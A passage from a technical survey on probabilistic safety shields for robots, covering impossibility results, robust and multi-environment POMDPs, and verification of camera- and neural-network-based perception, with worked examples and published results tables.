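Another remedy is to allow B only if the robot has not taken it before. The article argues against such rules because they are hard to compute and penalise the robot for dangers it has already escaped. After surviving one B, the robot faces the same future as if it had taken A. However, the limit of 0.1 applies to the probability of failure as calculated before the robot starts. An operator who sends out 1,000 robots and accepts 100 failures would lose about 344 if every robot kept choosing B. To stay within the limit, the shield has to take past risks into account.

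### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, studied what a shield with memory can achieve. Their shield receives the full history and the controller's proposed choice, which may be a random draw among several actions. It either passes the choice on or replaces it. They define two requirements for a limit λ:

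- *Strong safety*: with the shield, every controller fails with probability at most λ.
- *Strong permissiveness*: if a controller already meets the limit without a shield, the shield never changes its choices.

For λ = 0, the classical shield satisfies both. Heck and colleagues proved that for every limit λ strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can satisfy both.

The proof uses a very small model in which a lift takes a robot to floor 1 or floor 2 with equal probability. Each floor has a safe route and a fatal one, and the limit on the probability of failure is 0.5.

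| Route on floor 1 | Route on floor 2 | Probability of failure | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 0 | Yes |
| Fatal | Safe | 0.5 | Yes |
| Safe | Fatal | 0.5 | Yes |
| Fatal | Fatal | 1 | No |

A strongly permissive shield must not interfere with any of the first three policies, because each meets the limit. It therefore has to allow the fatal route on floor 1, which the second policy takes, and the fatal route on floor 2, which the third policy takes. But then it also allows the fourth policy, which proposes the same actions after the same histories and is certain to fail. Adding a random step before the lift adapts the proof to other limits.

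The probability of failure depends on what the robot would do on both floors, but the shield only ever observes one of them. This does not matter when the limit is zero, because a fatal route on either floor is enough to break the limit. The theorem also applies only to shields that must work with any controller, not to a single finished controller that a model checker can analyse in advance.

### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

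Since no shield can have both properties, Heck and colleagues designed shields that give up part of one. The *optimistic shield* assumes that the robot would have acted as safely as possible in every situation that did not arise. It keeps a running total of the extra risk the robot has taken:

risk taken = Σₖ Pr(hₖ) · (lowest risk after choice k − lowest risk before it)

Here hₖ is the history up to choice k, and Pr(hₖ) is the probability of that history given the robot's choices. The shield accepts a proposal if the total, including the proposal, is at most λ − r(s₀), where s₀ is the starting state. Otherwise it permits only the safest actions.

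In the lift example, the fatal route on floor 1 adds 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to the total, which is just within the limit. The fatal route on floor 2 also adds 0.5, and the robot visits only one floor in each run. The shield therefore allows both routes, and a robot that takes the fatal route on whichever floor it visits is certain to fail.

The *pessimistic shield* assumes that the robot would have acted as dangerously as possible everywhere else. It adds up how much the robot's choices have lowered the highest possible risk, and allows a risky choice only if that risk has fallen to λ. In the lift example, it blocks both fatal routes because the robot might have taken the fatal route on the other floor.

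The optimistic shield is strongly permissive but only weakly safe, meaning that on any single run, the choices it allows are consistent with some policy that meets the limit. The pessimistic shield is strongly safe but only weakly permissive, meaning that it blocks a proposal only if the choices so far are consistent with some policy that exceeds the limit. Neither weak guarantee holds in general for the shield of Jansen and colleagues.

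A *saturated shield* is strongly safe and cannot allow any further policy without becoming unsafe. In the lift example, one saturated shield allows the fatal route only on floor 1 and another only on floor 2. A third lets the robot take the fatal route with probability up to 0.3 on floor 1 and up to 0.7 on floor 2. None of them allows everything the others allow, so the designer has to choose. Heck and colleagues proved that a saturated shield always exists, but the general proof relies on the axiom of choice and gives no algorithm for constructing one.

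They approximate one from a log of the controller's past behaviour:

1. Start with a shield that allows only the safest actions.
2. Take a history and a choice from the log, and add permission for that choice after that history.
3. Compute the highest probability of failure among all policies that the enlarged shield would allow.
4. Keep the new permission if this probability is at most λ. Otherwise remove it.
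5. Repeat with the next entry in the log.

The order of the entries matters because early permissions leave less of the allowed risk for later ones. The same procedure can run while the robot works, as long as the shield changes only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, the robot could reach either floor 1 or floor 2 and then gain permission for the fatal route there. It would then always fail, even though each version of the shield is safe on its own.

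Heck and colleagues tested their shields on a slippery corridor with a pit, a device that must serve requests before its battery runs out, and two drone deliveries. The table shows results for controllers trained only for reward. Each pair gives the probability of failure, then the share of proposed actions that the shield allowed. The "additive" shield modifies the rule by Jansen and colleagues so that it can allow some risk even where the safest action has none.

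| Problem | Limit | Failure without a shield | Pessimistic | Additive | Optimistic | Built from a log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor | 0.1 | 0.125 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.101; 21% | 0.100; 20% |
| Battery | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.161; 100% | 0.050; 85% |
| Drone, 1,859 states | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.242; 100% | 0.200; 66% |
| Drone, 87,000 states | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0; 16% | 0.139; 92% | 0.586; 97% | 0.200; 74% |

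In these tests, the pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as one that accepts no risk. The additive shield's effect was hard to predict. In the battery problem, it blocked nothing, and the controller failed almost ten times as often as the limit permits. In the larger drone problem, it allowed more actions than the log-based shield and still had fewer failures. A designer could learn this only by analysing that particular controller, whereas the log-based shield meets the limit with every controller.

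The main drawback of the log-based shield is the amount of data it needs. The experiments used logs of a million steps, although in most cases the share of allowed actions was close to its maximum after 40,000 steps. The finished shield handled at least 1,600 decisions a second and needed less than 500 MB of memory.

### Making the controller declare its risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get round the impossibility result by requiring more information from the controller. They add a number q to each state, which is the highest probability of failure still permitted from there. When the controller picks an action a, it must also declare a level q′(s′) for every possible next state, subject to two conditions:

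Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) · q′(s′) ≤ q  and  q′(s′) ≥ r(s′)

The first condition keeps the average permitted risk from rising. The second ensures that the robot can always stay within the permitted risk by acting as safely as possible.

In the lift example, q starts at 0.5. Before the lift moves, the controller must declare how it will divide the risk, for example 1 for floor 1 and 0 for floor 2. It can then take the fatal route only on floor 1. A shield in the framework of Heck and colleagues never receives this declaration.

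Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy that chooses its action from the current state and level meets the limit, both during and after training. The best policy in the enlarged model also achieves nearly as much reward as the best of all policies that meet the limit. However, the designer has to train the controller to declare these levels, so the method cannot simply be added to a finished controller. *ProSh* (2025) extends the idea to learners without a known model, but it limits an expected discounted cost, and its guarantees are approximate.

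### When the robot cannot see its state

Heck and colleagues assume that the MDP is fully known and that the shield observes the state. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also assume that the shield observes the state, but they need only the part of the model that matters for safety. The impossibility theorem also applies to POMDPs, because an MDP is a POMDP in which every observation reveals the state. The new shields are harder to extend to POMDPs. In principle, a shield could keep the same running totals in the belief MDP, which is fully observable. But it would need the lowest possible risk from each belief, and there may be infinitely many beliefs.

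Averaging each state's lowest risk, weighted by the belief, does not solve this problem. In the look-alike aisles with pits on opposite sides, the average is 0 because each aisle has a safe turn, but the robot cannot tell which aisle it is in, so either turn fails with probability 1/2.

Junges and colleagues note that almost-sure specifications have a largest winning region but numerical limits do not, even in an MDP. Policies that win almost surely from different belief supports can be combined into one that wins from all of them, but policies that meet a numerical limit cannot always be combined in this way, as with the two floors.

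A designer could still list all beliefs from which some policy keeps the risk within 0.1, but a shield could not use this list as a winning region. Staying on the list does not keep the risk within 0.1, because a robot that keeps choosing B stays on it until it fails. An action can also meet the limit even if it might take the robot off the list. For example, an action might lead to a belief where the robot is completely safe with probability 0.95, and otherwise to one where failure is certain. Its total risk is 0.05, but the second belief is not on the list.

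A simpler approach is to set a threshold on the belief, as in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, which builds on a base shield for perfect perception. If the sensor model is known exactly, the test for an action a in belief b is:

Σ b(s), over all states s in which the base shield allows a, ≥ β

With β = 0.95, there is at most a 5% chance that the base shield would have blocked the action in the true state. If the actions the base shield allows always keep the robot inside a safe set, the robot leaves that set with probability at most 5% at any one step. These risks can add up to 50% over ten steps and 100% over twenty, at which point the bound no longer limits the probability of leaving the set.

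A threshold can also leave the robot stuck. In the look-alike aisles, each of the two turns is safe with probability 0.5, so a shield with β = 0.95 blocks both.

### Shields for online planners

Many robots with large POMDPs use an online planner, which chooses one action at a time while the robot runs. A common one, POMCP (Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning), approximates the belief with sampled states called particles. Before each action, it simulates thousands of possible futures from these particles and picks the action with the highest estimated reward, but this does not by itself guarantee safety.

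*Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (Sheng, Parker and Feng, 2023) combined POMCP with shields for almost-sure reach-avoid specifications. It used the support-based shield, with POMCP's particles as the belief support. In one example, a robot on a slippery grid is in the second or third cell of a row, with an obstacle in the fifth. A move east sometimes carries the robot two cells, which would take it from the third cell into the obstacle, so the shield removes that move.

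The shield can check only the robot's next action, or it can check every action in every simulated future. The designer can compute a single winning region for the whole POMDP or a separate one for each part, such as a room. The room-by-room calculation starts with the room that contains the goal. Doorways into that room's winning region become goals for the neighbouring rooms, and the calculation continues backwards from there. Working by room is faster but can miss a safe route that leaves a room and later returns to it.

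Sheng and colleagues ran 40,000 simulations before each action and averaged the results over ten runs. The table shows the shields computed by parts.

| Problem | States | Bad states visited without a shield | Reward without a shield | Reward, next action checked | Reward, all simulated actions checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, grid size 9 | 82 | 1.9 | 974 | 939 | 964 |
| Refuelling, grid size 9 | 470 | 40.0 | 742 | −260 | 761 |
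| Refuelling, grid size 12 | 1,081 | 192.1 | −199 | −248 | 934 |
| Rock collection, grid size 8 | 37,000 | 0.5 | 1,013 | 407 | 1,092 |
| Rock collection, grid size 9 | 1.2 million | 1.9 | 1,008 | −119 | 540 |

No shielded robot entered a bad state in any of these runs. For the last three problems, computing a single winning region took longer than the one-hour limit. Planning took at most about 1.5 seconds per step, with or without a shield.

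Checking only the next action often reduced the reward sharply. The planner's estimates then include futures in which the robot takes actions that the shield will later block, so the planner may choose an action because of a reward that the robot can never collect.

The particles weaken the guarantee because they can miss a state that is possible but unlikely. The experiments started with 10,000 particles. That many independent samples would miss a state with a probability of 1 in 10,000 about 37% of the time, and the shield may then allow an action that is unsafe in that state. Sheng and colleagues acknowledge this risk and argue that a large enough set of particles provides safety. Tracking the exact belief support would remove the risk, provided the model is complete.

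*Safe POMDP Online Planning among Dynamic Agents via Adaptive Conformal Prediction* (2024) extends this method to robots that move among other agents, such as pedestrians. At each step, the program predicts the agents' paths, surrounds the predicted positions with error regions and computes a new winning region for every future step it considers. The shield then checks the particles at each simulated step against that step's winning region.

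*Rule-based Shielding for Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Planning* (2021) blocks actions that do not fit experts' descriptions of how the planner should behave. Sheng and colleagues describe a later version that learns numerical thresholds for such rules from the planner's past decisions. One learned rule is that the robot usually moves fast if the probability of a cluttered aisle is below 7%. This is again a threshold on the belief, and it does not limit the probability of a collision over the whole run.

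## What changes when the model's probabilities are only known within bounds?

The colour-sensing robot's guarantee of 0.729 depends on each move succeeding with probability exactly 0.9. Engineers usually estimate such numbers from data and can justify only a range. If tests show that the probability lies between 0.85 and 0.95, the same policy guarantees only 0.85³ ≈ 0.614.

A *robust MDP* replaces each probability distribution with a set of distributions, called the uncertainty set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the available data. A robust POMDP does the same for a robot that cannot see its full state. In both models, the robot plays against "nature", an imaginary opponent that picks the most harmful probabilities in the set. Each outcome is then drawn at random according to those probabilities.

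### Nature's choice when nothing is hidden

Most methods assume that the uncertainty sets are independent, so nature's choice for one state and action does not limit its choices elsewhere. (Papers call this (s, a)-rectangularity.) With full observation and a fixed number of steps, the best guaranteed probability of success then follows from a backward calculation:

Vₕ(s) = maxₐ min_P Σₛ′ P(s′) · Vₕ₋₁(s′)

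Here h is the number of steps left, and P ranges over the uncertainty set for state s and action a. If the set consists of intervals, the minimum is easy to find. Nature gives every outcome its lowest allowed probability, then adds the remaining probability to the worst outcomes first. Suppose a move has these possible outcomes:

| Outcome | Value | Allowed probability | Nature's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
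| Reach the goal | 1 | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Stay in place | 0.5 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Crash | 0 | 0 to 0.1 | 0.1 |

The lowest probabilities add up to 0.8. Nature gives 0.1 of the remaining 0.2 to the crash, the most the interval allows, and the other 0.1 to staying in place. The value of the move is therefore 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Berthon and colleagues report that basic reachability questions can be answered in polynomial time if each probability may be wrong by up to ε independently of the others. If several transitions depend on the same unknown parameters, the known upper bounds on computational complexity are higher.

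Guarantees based on belief supports need no such calculation, because they depend only on which transitions are possible. A reach-avoid guarantee can fail only if an interval has a lower bound of 0, because nature can then rule out a transition that the robot needs to reach its goal. An avoid guarantee still holds in that case.

### A dented blade or a changing wind

A full specification of a robust POMDP includes when nature chooses the probabilities. *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a delivery drone that drifts off course with an unknown probability. If a dented blade causes the drift, the probability stays the same for the whole flight, but if wind causes it, the probability can change at every step.

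Some cases fall in between. Suppose a town is trying out positions for monitors that detect drones in no-fly zones. A drone's chance of being detected can change during the trial but becomes fixed once the town settles on the positions. Bovy and colleagues call this property *stickiness*, and their definition lets the designer state when each probability becomes fixed.

When the robot observes the full state and the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently within their bounds, the guarantee is the same whether the probabilities are fixed but unknown or can change at every step. Garud Iyengar proved this in 2005 for a finite number of steps and for discounted rewards. The robot can then act optimally without memory, so it responds to a state in the same way on every visit. Against that response, changing the probabilities between visits does no more harm than keeping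 the worst ones fixed.

A robot with hidden state generally needs memory, and this argument then fails. Bovy and colleagues give an example, retold here with coloured lights. The robot sees a green or a red light, each with probability 1/2. After a green light it arrives in place P with probability 0.9 and in place Q with probability 0.1. After a red light it always arrives in Q. The two places look the same. Chance then decides which action will earn a reward, using a probability p or q that nature picks between 0.1 and 0.9:

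| Place | Outcome | Otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| P | With probability p, action a earns 200 | Action b earns 100 |
| Q | With probability q, action b earns 200 | Action a earns 100 |

The other action earns nothing. The robot does not see the outcome before it acts, so it can base its choice only on the light it remembers. The uncertainty sets are independent, because p affects only P and q affects only Q. The best policies on both sides are:

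| | Fixed probabilities | Changing probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Nature's q after a green light | 1/3 | 0.1 |
| Nature's q after a red light | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Robot's chance of picking a after green | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Robot's chance of picking a after red | 7/10 | 2/3 |
| Guaranteed expected reward | 66 2/3 | 65 1/2 |

After a green light the robot usually picks b, so a low q would reduce its reward. But if q were 0.1 after a red light too, the robot would always pick a there and earn 90 on average, raising its expected reward over both lights to about 77. If nature must choose q once, it therefore chooses 1/3. If it can choose again at every step, it can use 0.1 only after green. The state is Q after either light, but the robot's memory differs, and nature can base its choice on that memory.

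The two guarantees differ by only about one point, but using the wrong policy can lower the guarantee by more. The policy that guarantees 66 2/3 when the probabilities are fixed guarantees only 62 2/3 when they can change, because nature can then raise q to 0.9 after a red light. The policy designed for changing probabilities earns at least 65 1/2 in both cases.

In an extended version of the example, the guarantee is about 74.0 for fixed probabilities and 70.8 for changing ones. The guarantee is 71.9 if a probability becomes fixed once nature's observations suggest it may have affected a transition.

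### Does nature see the action first?

The other assumption concerns the order of play. Suppose a robot chooses between actions a and b. Action a earns 300 with probability p, and action b earns 300 with probability 1 − p, where p lies between 0.1 and 0.9.

If nature sees the action before it picks p, it sets p to 0.1 after a and to 0.9 after b, so either action earns 30 on average. If nature has to pick p first, the robot can toss a coin and earn 150 on average whatever p is. As with the bolted doors, a coin helps only if the opponent cannot see the result. When both sides choose simultaneously, the guarantee is the same as when nature picks first, because in these models the robot never directly sees nature's choice.

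This example has no hidden state. The order in which the agent and nature choose matters because one number controls both actions, so the uncertainty sets are not independent. If each action had its own probability, nature could set both chances of a reward to 0.1 in advance, and seeing the action would not help it. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with Lₚ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) takes independent sets to mean that nature sees the chosen action before it picks the probabilities.

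The effect remains even when nature's choices are partly independent. In another example from Bovy and colleagues, nature's choices for different actions are independent, but its choices for the same action in different states are linked. The guarantee is 40 if nature sees the action and 51 3/7 if it does not.

### The game behind a robust POMDP

Bovy and colleagues turn every robust POMDP into a partially observable stochastic game, the kind of model that the safety games with hidden state and chance moves belong to. If nature moves second, each round goes as follows:

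1. The position consists of the robot's state and any probabilities that are already fixed. The robot picks an action from its history of observations.
2. Nature sees the action and picks probabilities from the uncertainty set, keeping those that are already fixed.
3. Chance draws the next state from these probabilities, and the new position records any that have just become fixed.

Every policy in the robust POMDP has a counterpart in the game that earns the same expected reward against the corresponding policy of nature. The game for the wind has finitely many positions, although nature has infinitely many choices in each round. In the game for the dented blade, nature makes only one real choice, but each position has to record it, so there are infinitely many positions.

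Bovy and colleagues proved that the game always has an equilibrium when it lasts a finite number of steps. An equilibrium is a pair of policies in which neither side can gain by changing its own policy alone. The robot therefore has a best policy, and the reward this policy guarantees equals the lowest reward to which nature can limit the robot. Standard theorems did not cover this case because nature has infinitely many choices. Bovy and colleagues left open whether an equilibrium always exists for discounted rewards over an infinite horizon.

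Latha and colleagues proved that the two kinds of model reduce to each other. They make the game finite by requiring each uncertainty set to be a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Nature then needs to choose only among the corners. For instance, if the corners are 0.85 and 0.95, nature can produce a probability of 0.9 by tossing a fair coin between them.

The opposite reduction is harder because nature in a game may receive a new observation after the robot acts, while nature in a robust POMDP must respond to the action immediately. Latha and colleagues therefore add a step in which the robot has only one possible action, and nature receives its observation during this step before choosing.

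The reductions that transfer complexity results from games to robust POMDPs assume that nature can choose the probabilities again at every step, after seeing the robot's action. The results therefore apply to uncertainty that can change from step to step, such as wind, but not automatically to a fixed unknown, such as the effect of a dented blade.

### Two tools, two worst cases

Because of these assumptions, two correct tools can report different "worst-case" guarantees for what looks like the same model. Bovy and colleagues classified six earlier methods, most of which had left their assumptions implicit:

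| Method | When nature chooses | Who moves first |
|---|---|---|
| Osogami (2015) | At every step | Robot |
| Chamie and Mostafa (2018) | At every step | Robot |
| Saghafian (2018) | At every step | Robot |
| Nakao and colleagues (2021) | At every step | Robot |
| Suilen and colleagues (2020) | Once | Nature |
| Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) | Once | Nature |

Saghafian's paper defines its problem with a model that is unknown but fixed, yet its algorithm lets nature choose again at every step.

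A designer who is unsure which assumptions fit should let nature, the player that sets the probabilities within their bounds, choose again at every step after seeing the robot's action. Nature could still make the same choice every time or ignore the action, so the guarantee also holds when the probabilities are fixed, as with a dented blade. A guarantee that assumes fixed probabilities may fail when they change, as they can in wind.

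However, the cautious assumption can greatly weaken the guarantee. Suppose a robot's wheel always pulls to one side, but the designer does not know which. The robot can make a test move in open space, see which way it drifts and then steer correctly through five narrow doors. If the model lets nature choose the side again before each door, the test move is useless. The best the robot can then guarantee is a 1/32 probability of passing safely through all five doors, even if it steers by coin toss and can hide the results from nature.

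### When the true model is on a list

A *multi-environment POMDP* can represent the case of the wheel. It is a finite list of POMDPs with the same states, actions and observations. One of them is the true model throughout, but the robot is not told which. Such a list can also come from experts who disagree about the model. The aim is to find a single policy with the best worst-case result over the list.

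*Multi-Environment POMDPs* reduces this problem to a POMDP with an unknown starting belief by adding the name of the true model to the hidden state. Nature then chooses only the starting belief. The paper also proves that uncertainty about the sensor model can be rewritten as uncertainty about transitions, and vice versa. A method that handles only one kind can therefore be used for both, although the rewritten model is larger.

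Randomness can be useful even when nature makes only a single move, although an ordinary POMDP never requires it. *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* (Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one decision and two possible models. One action earns 1 only in the first model, and another earns 1 only in the second. Committing to either action guarantees nothing, while a coin toss between them guarantees 0.5 on average. A coin toss between two other actions guarantees 0.75 on average, although neither is the best choice in either model.

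Brice and colleagues proved that, with n possible models, the robot needs to randomize only once, at the start, by drawing one of at most n deterministic policies to follow to the end. Each deterministic policy has n expected rewards, one per model, and mixing policies averages these lists of rewards. A theorem from geometry then limits how many policies the mixture needs.

When the true model could be any of several POMDPs, finding the best guarantee for a fixed number of steps is PSPACE-complete, as it is for a single POMDP. A practical algorithm keeps a separate belief for each model and drops any model that could not have produced the observations so far. It ran significantly faster than the exact algorithm in *Multi-Environment POMDPs*.

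### Robust controllers with finite memory

Exact methods do not scale to very long lists or to unlimited running times, so other methods search for a good finite-state controller. Suilen and colleagues (2020) used convex optimisation to find memoryless controllers for POMDPs with probability intervals, and Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) extended this to controllers with memory. Berthon and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for memoryless controllers.

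Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, search for a controller that works for every model on a list. Their algorithm repeats two steps:

1. The tool PAYNT finds the model on which the current controller performs worst. It avoids checking the models one by one by merging transitions that several models share.
2. The algorithm adjusts the controller's probabilities in ten small steps that improve its performance on that model.

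When time runs out, the algorithm returns the controller with the best worst-case value found so far. PAYNT has computed that worst case, so the value is guaranteed for every model on the list. However, a better controller may exist, since improving performance on one model can worsen it on another.

In a small example, a robot has to cross a grid with an obstacle in one of three places. It cannot see its position, but it can tell whether the obstacle is in its row, and wind sometimes pushes it south. A controller designed for one obstacle position averages at least one collision in at least one of the other two. The robust controller has two memory nodes and first moves north at least twice to counter the wind. Its collision probability is at most 2% in the worst case.

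Galesloot and colleagues compared their algorithm with four baselines, which either optimised a controller for each model separately and kept the most robust one, or optimised a controller for the average over the models. The baselines could not handle the full lists of models, so they trained on ten. Each score in the table is for the best of the four baselines. A score of 1 means that it matched the new algorithm's worst-case value, and lower scores are worse. Every method had a one-hour limit.

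| Problem | Models on the list | States per model | Tested on the same ten models | Tested on the full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, size 10 | 81 | 299 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Network | 140 | about 4,000 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | about 13,000 | 1.05 | 1.10 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 86 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Obstacles, size 8 | about 12,000 | 380 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| DPM | about 131,000 | 737 | 0.95 | 0.64 |

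The comparison on ten models is fairer, because the new algorithm also trained on only those ten. The new algorithm won on four of the six problems, usually by a modest margin. For the full lists, it trained on every model, and its lead over the best baseline was widest on DPM, the problem with the longest list. On the Avoid problem, training on the full list was worse than training on ten models, perhaps because the larger problem needed more than an hour. The version trained on ten scored 1.23 on the full list.

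These scores measure expected reward or cost, so they reflect safety only through the penalty for hitting an obstacle. A designer who needs a limit on the probability of collision should check the finished controller against that limit separately.

*Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) computes how far the observation probabilities may deviate from their assumed values before a fixed finite-state controller stops meeting its specification. The method starts with the controller and finds this tolerance, rather than starting with intervals and searching for a policy. An engineer can then compare the tolerance with the measured errors of the real sensor.

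## How do guarantees carry over to cameras and neural networks?

The sensors in the earlier examples had few possible readings, such as the colour of a cell or the open sides of a corridor. A camera has too many possible images to list, so nobody can write down the probability of each image in each state. Designers usually treat the camera and the neural network behind it as a single sensor whose observation is the network's output, such as the label "left of the centre line". They can then estimate the sensor model by running the network on labelled images and counting how often each true state produces each output.

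### A table in place of the camera

A common test case is TaxiNet, a neural network in an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. From each camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading. A controller uses these estimates to steer the aircraft straight, left or right. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the centre line and within 35 degrees of its direction.

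Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, verified the whole loop of camera, network, controller and aircraft. They divided the positions into five ranges and the headings into three, then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 labelled images. These are their counts for the heading:

| True heading | Network reports left | Network reports straight | Network reports right | Images |
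|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 2,010 | 91 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Straight | 2,139 | 4,748 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Right | 211 | 744 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by the total for its row gives the sensor model. An aircraft heading straight, for instance, gets the correct label with probability 4,748 / 7,035 = 0.675. For position, the probability of a correct label is 0.842 on the centre line but only 0.254 at the far left.

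With these probabilities, the system becomes a Markov chain. The state determines the probabilities of the labels, the labels determine the controller's action, and the action determines the next state. In the published model, an aircraft that starts on the centre line and heads straight turns right by mistake with probability 0.27, which leaves it to the right of the line and heading right. From there, the network's errors cause a second right turn with probability 0.037, which takes the aircraft past the heading limit. The risk of this failure within two actions is about 0.27 × 0.037 = 0.01. The model checker PRISM adds up the probabilities of all such sequences, which took less than 0.1 seconds for 30 steps. The size of the table depends only on the number of labels, so a much larger network would be no harder to analyse.

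Păsăreanu and colleagues also added a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. About 82% of the images passed, and on these the heading accuracy rose from 70% to 76%, which lowered the computed risk. After a rejection the system takes another image, and it stops after a set number of rejections in a row. With ten attempts, the probability in the model that all ten images are rejected is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. This assumes that images pass or fail independently, but in fog one rejected image would probably be followed by another.

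The analysis assumes that the 11,108 images are independent samples of what the camera will see, and that conditions never change. Even then, the counts give only estimates. The network never reported "right" in 2,101 images of an aircraft heading left, but at 95% confidence the true error rate could still be as high as 0.0018. The researchers computed confidence intervals for the probability of failure, but they left out transitions that never occurred in the data and could not get beyond four steps within two hours.

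### From counts to intervals

A faster way to allow for limited data is to put an interval around each entry in the table and verify the model against the worst values in the intervals. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, do this for a car that brakes when a neural network detects an obstacle. They build the sensor model in three steps:

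1. Divide the possible distances to the obstacle into bins.
2. For each bin, compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of detection. This kind of confidence interval contains the true value at least as often as promised, however few images there are.
3. Widen the interval to allow for differences within the bin.

The last step matters in their synthetic test case, where the probability of detection falls from 0.62 at 30 metres to 0.38 at 40 metres. If one bin covers this range, its average is about 0.5, and the confidence interval shrinks towards 0.5 as the number of images grows. A car at 40 metres would then have a much lower chance of detecting the obstacle than the model allows. The method estimates the variation within each bin by fitting a smooth curve to all the data, and here it would extend the interval by 0.24 on each side.

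For a car that starts 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, the bounds with widening contained the measured probability of safety at every bin width. Without widening, they did so only for very small bins. But small bins contain fewer images each, so their confidence intervals are wider.

Cleaveland and colleagues proved that the true probability of safety lies within the computed bounds with a chosen confidence, such as 95%. At 95% confidence with 20 bins, each interval may miss the true value with probability at most 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025. The theorem also assumes that the fitted curve varies at least as much within each bin as the true probability does. The synthetic test met this assumption by design, because its true probabilities followed the same type of curve. A real detector might fail at one distance, perhaps because of a reflection, and a smooth curve would miss that.

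### Using the network's own confidence

A table records only the label, but many networks also output a probability for each label. A sharp image and a blurred one may get the same label with very different probabilities. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, put these probabilities directly into the belief update. Let f(s′ | image) be the probability that the network gives to state s′. The new belief is then:

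b′(s′) ∝ f(s′ | image) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s)

The symbol ∝ means the results still have to be scaled to add up to one. The network's output replaces the sensor model O in Bayes' rule. This is valid if the network's probabilities do not already favour some states because they were more common in the training images. Schäfers and colleagues proved that the update is exact if the network's probabilities are exact.

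They tested it on tasks that measure reward. In one, a robot crosses a grid where each cell is a type of flower, and it must pick one type and avoid poisonous ones. The robot scored 56.6 with the new update, 57.8 with perfect perception and 24.3 when it ignored the images. A robot trained end to end, from images to actions, scored 34.5.

The method works less well when the network is confident and wrong. In another task, a car at a crossing had to recognise the colour of a traffic light, and the network often gave high probabilities to wrong colours when the images were noisy. The researchers also tried discarding images the network was uncertain about, but this cannot catch confident errors, which compound over successive images. If the car starts with equal belief in red and green, and two images of a red light each get a probability of 0.99 for green, its belief in green rises to 0.9999.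 A shield that used this belief would let the car cross, so the method offers no safety guarantee unless the error in the network's probabilities has a known bound.

### Conformal shields

Another approach makes the network return a set of states instead of a single one. Conformal prediction chooses the set so that it contains the true state with probability at least 1 − α, for an α the designer picks. In a standard version, the designer runs the network on calibration images that it did not train on and records the probability it gives to the true state in each. The designer then chooses a cut-off that this probability meets in slightly more than a fraction 1 − α of the images. For a new image, the set contains every state whose probability meets the cut-off.

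*Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines these sets with a shield for a robot that sees its state. This base shield allows action a in state s if r(s, a), the lowest risk of failure that any policy can achieve after taking a in s, is at most a limit p. The conformal shield allows an action only if the base shield allows it in every state in the set.

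The shield cannot allow any action if the states in the set need conflicting ones, as in the look-alike aisles. At the far left of the taxiway, for example, an aircraft heading left must turn right, but an aircraft heading right must not.

The *local* guarantee that Scarbro and colleagues aim for concerns a single allowed action a in the true state s:

Pr( r(s, a) ≤ p ) ≥ 1 − α

It is optimistic because r(s, a) assumes that the robot will see its state perfectly from the next step on. The paper states this guarantee as a goal but does not prove it. Conformal prediction requires the calibration images and the new image to be *exchangeable*, meaning that all orderings of them are equally likely. But the calibration images come from a robot that acts at random without a shield. A shielded robot visits different states, so its camera records a different mixture of images. The researchers suggest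 collecting new calibration images with the shield in place and repeating the process, but leave this to future work.

Their *whole-run* guarantee is a proved theorem, but only for perfect perception. If the robot starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, its probability of failure within H steps is at most:

1 − (1 − p)ᴴ

With p = 0.1 and H = 30, this bound is 0.96, so it rules out very little.

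Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield on a simulated wheeled robot that stood in for the aircraft, using 5,500 images. Raising 1 − α from 0.95 to 0.995 reduced the probability of failure but made the sets larger, so the robot got stuck much more often. At 0.95, the shielded robot rarely got stuck and completed more runs than a robot whose shield used a single label.

### A shield that tracks a set of beliefs

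A conformal shield uses only the latest image and treats all states in the set alike. The shield in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* also uses the history and the probabilities. It works in four steps, and the designer carries out the first two in advance.

**1. The designer builds a base shield** for a chosen safe set C of states. In each state, the shield allows the actions that keep the robot in C with probability at least γ. The designer must know the transition probabilities exactly.

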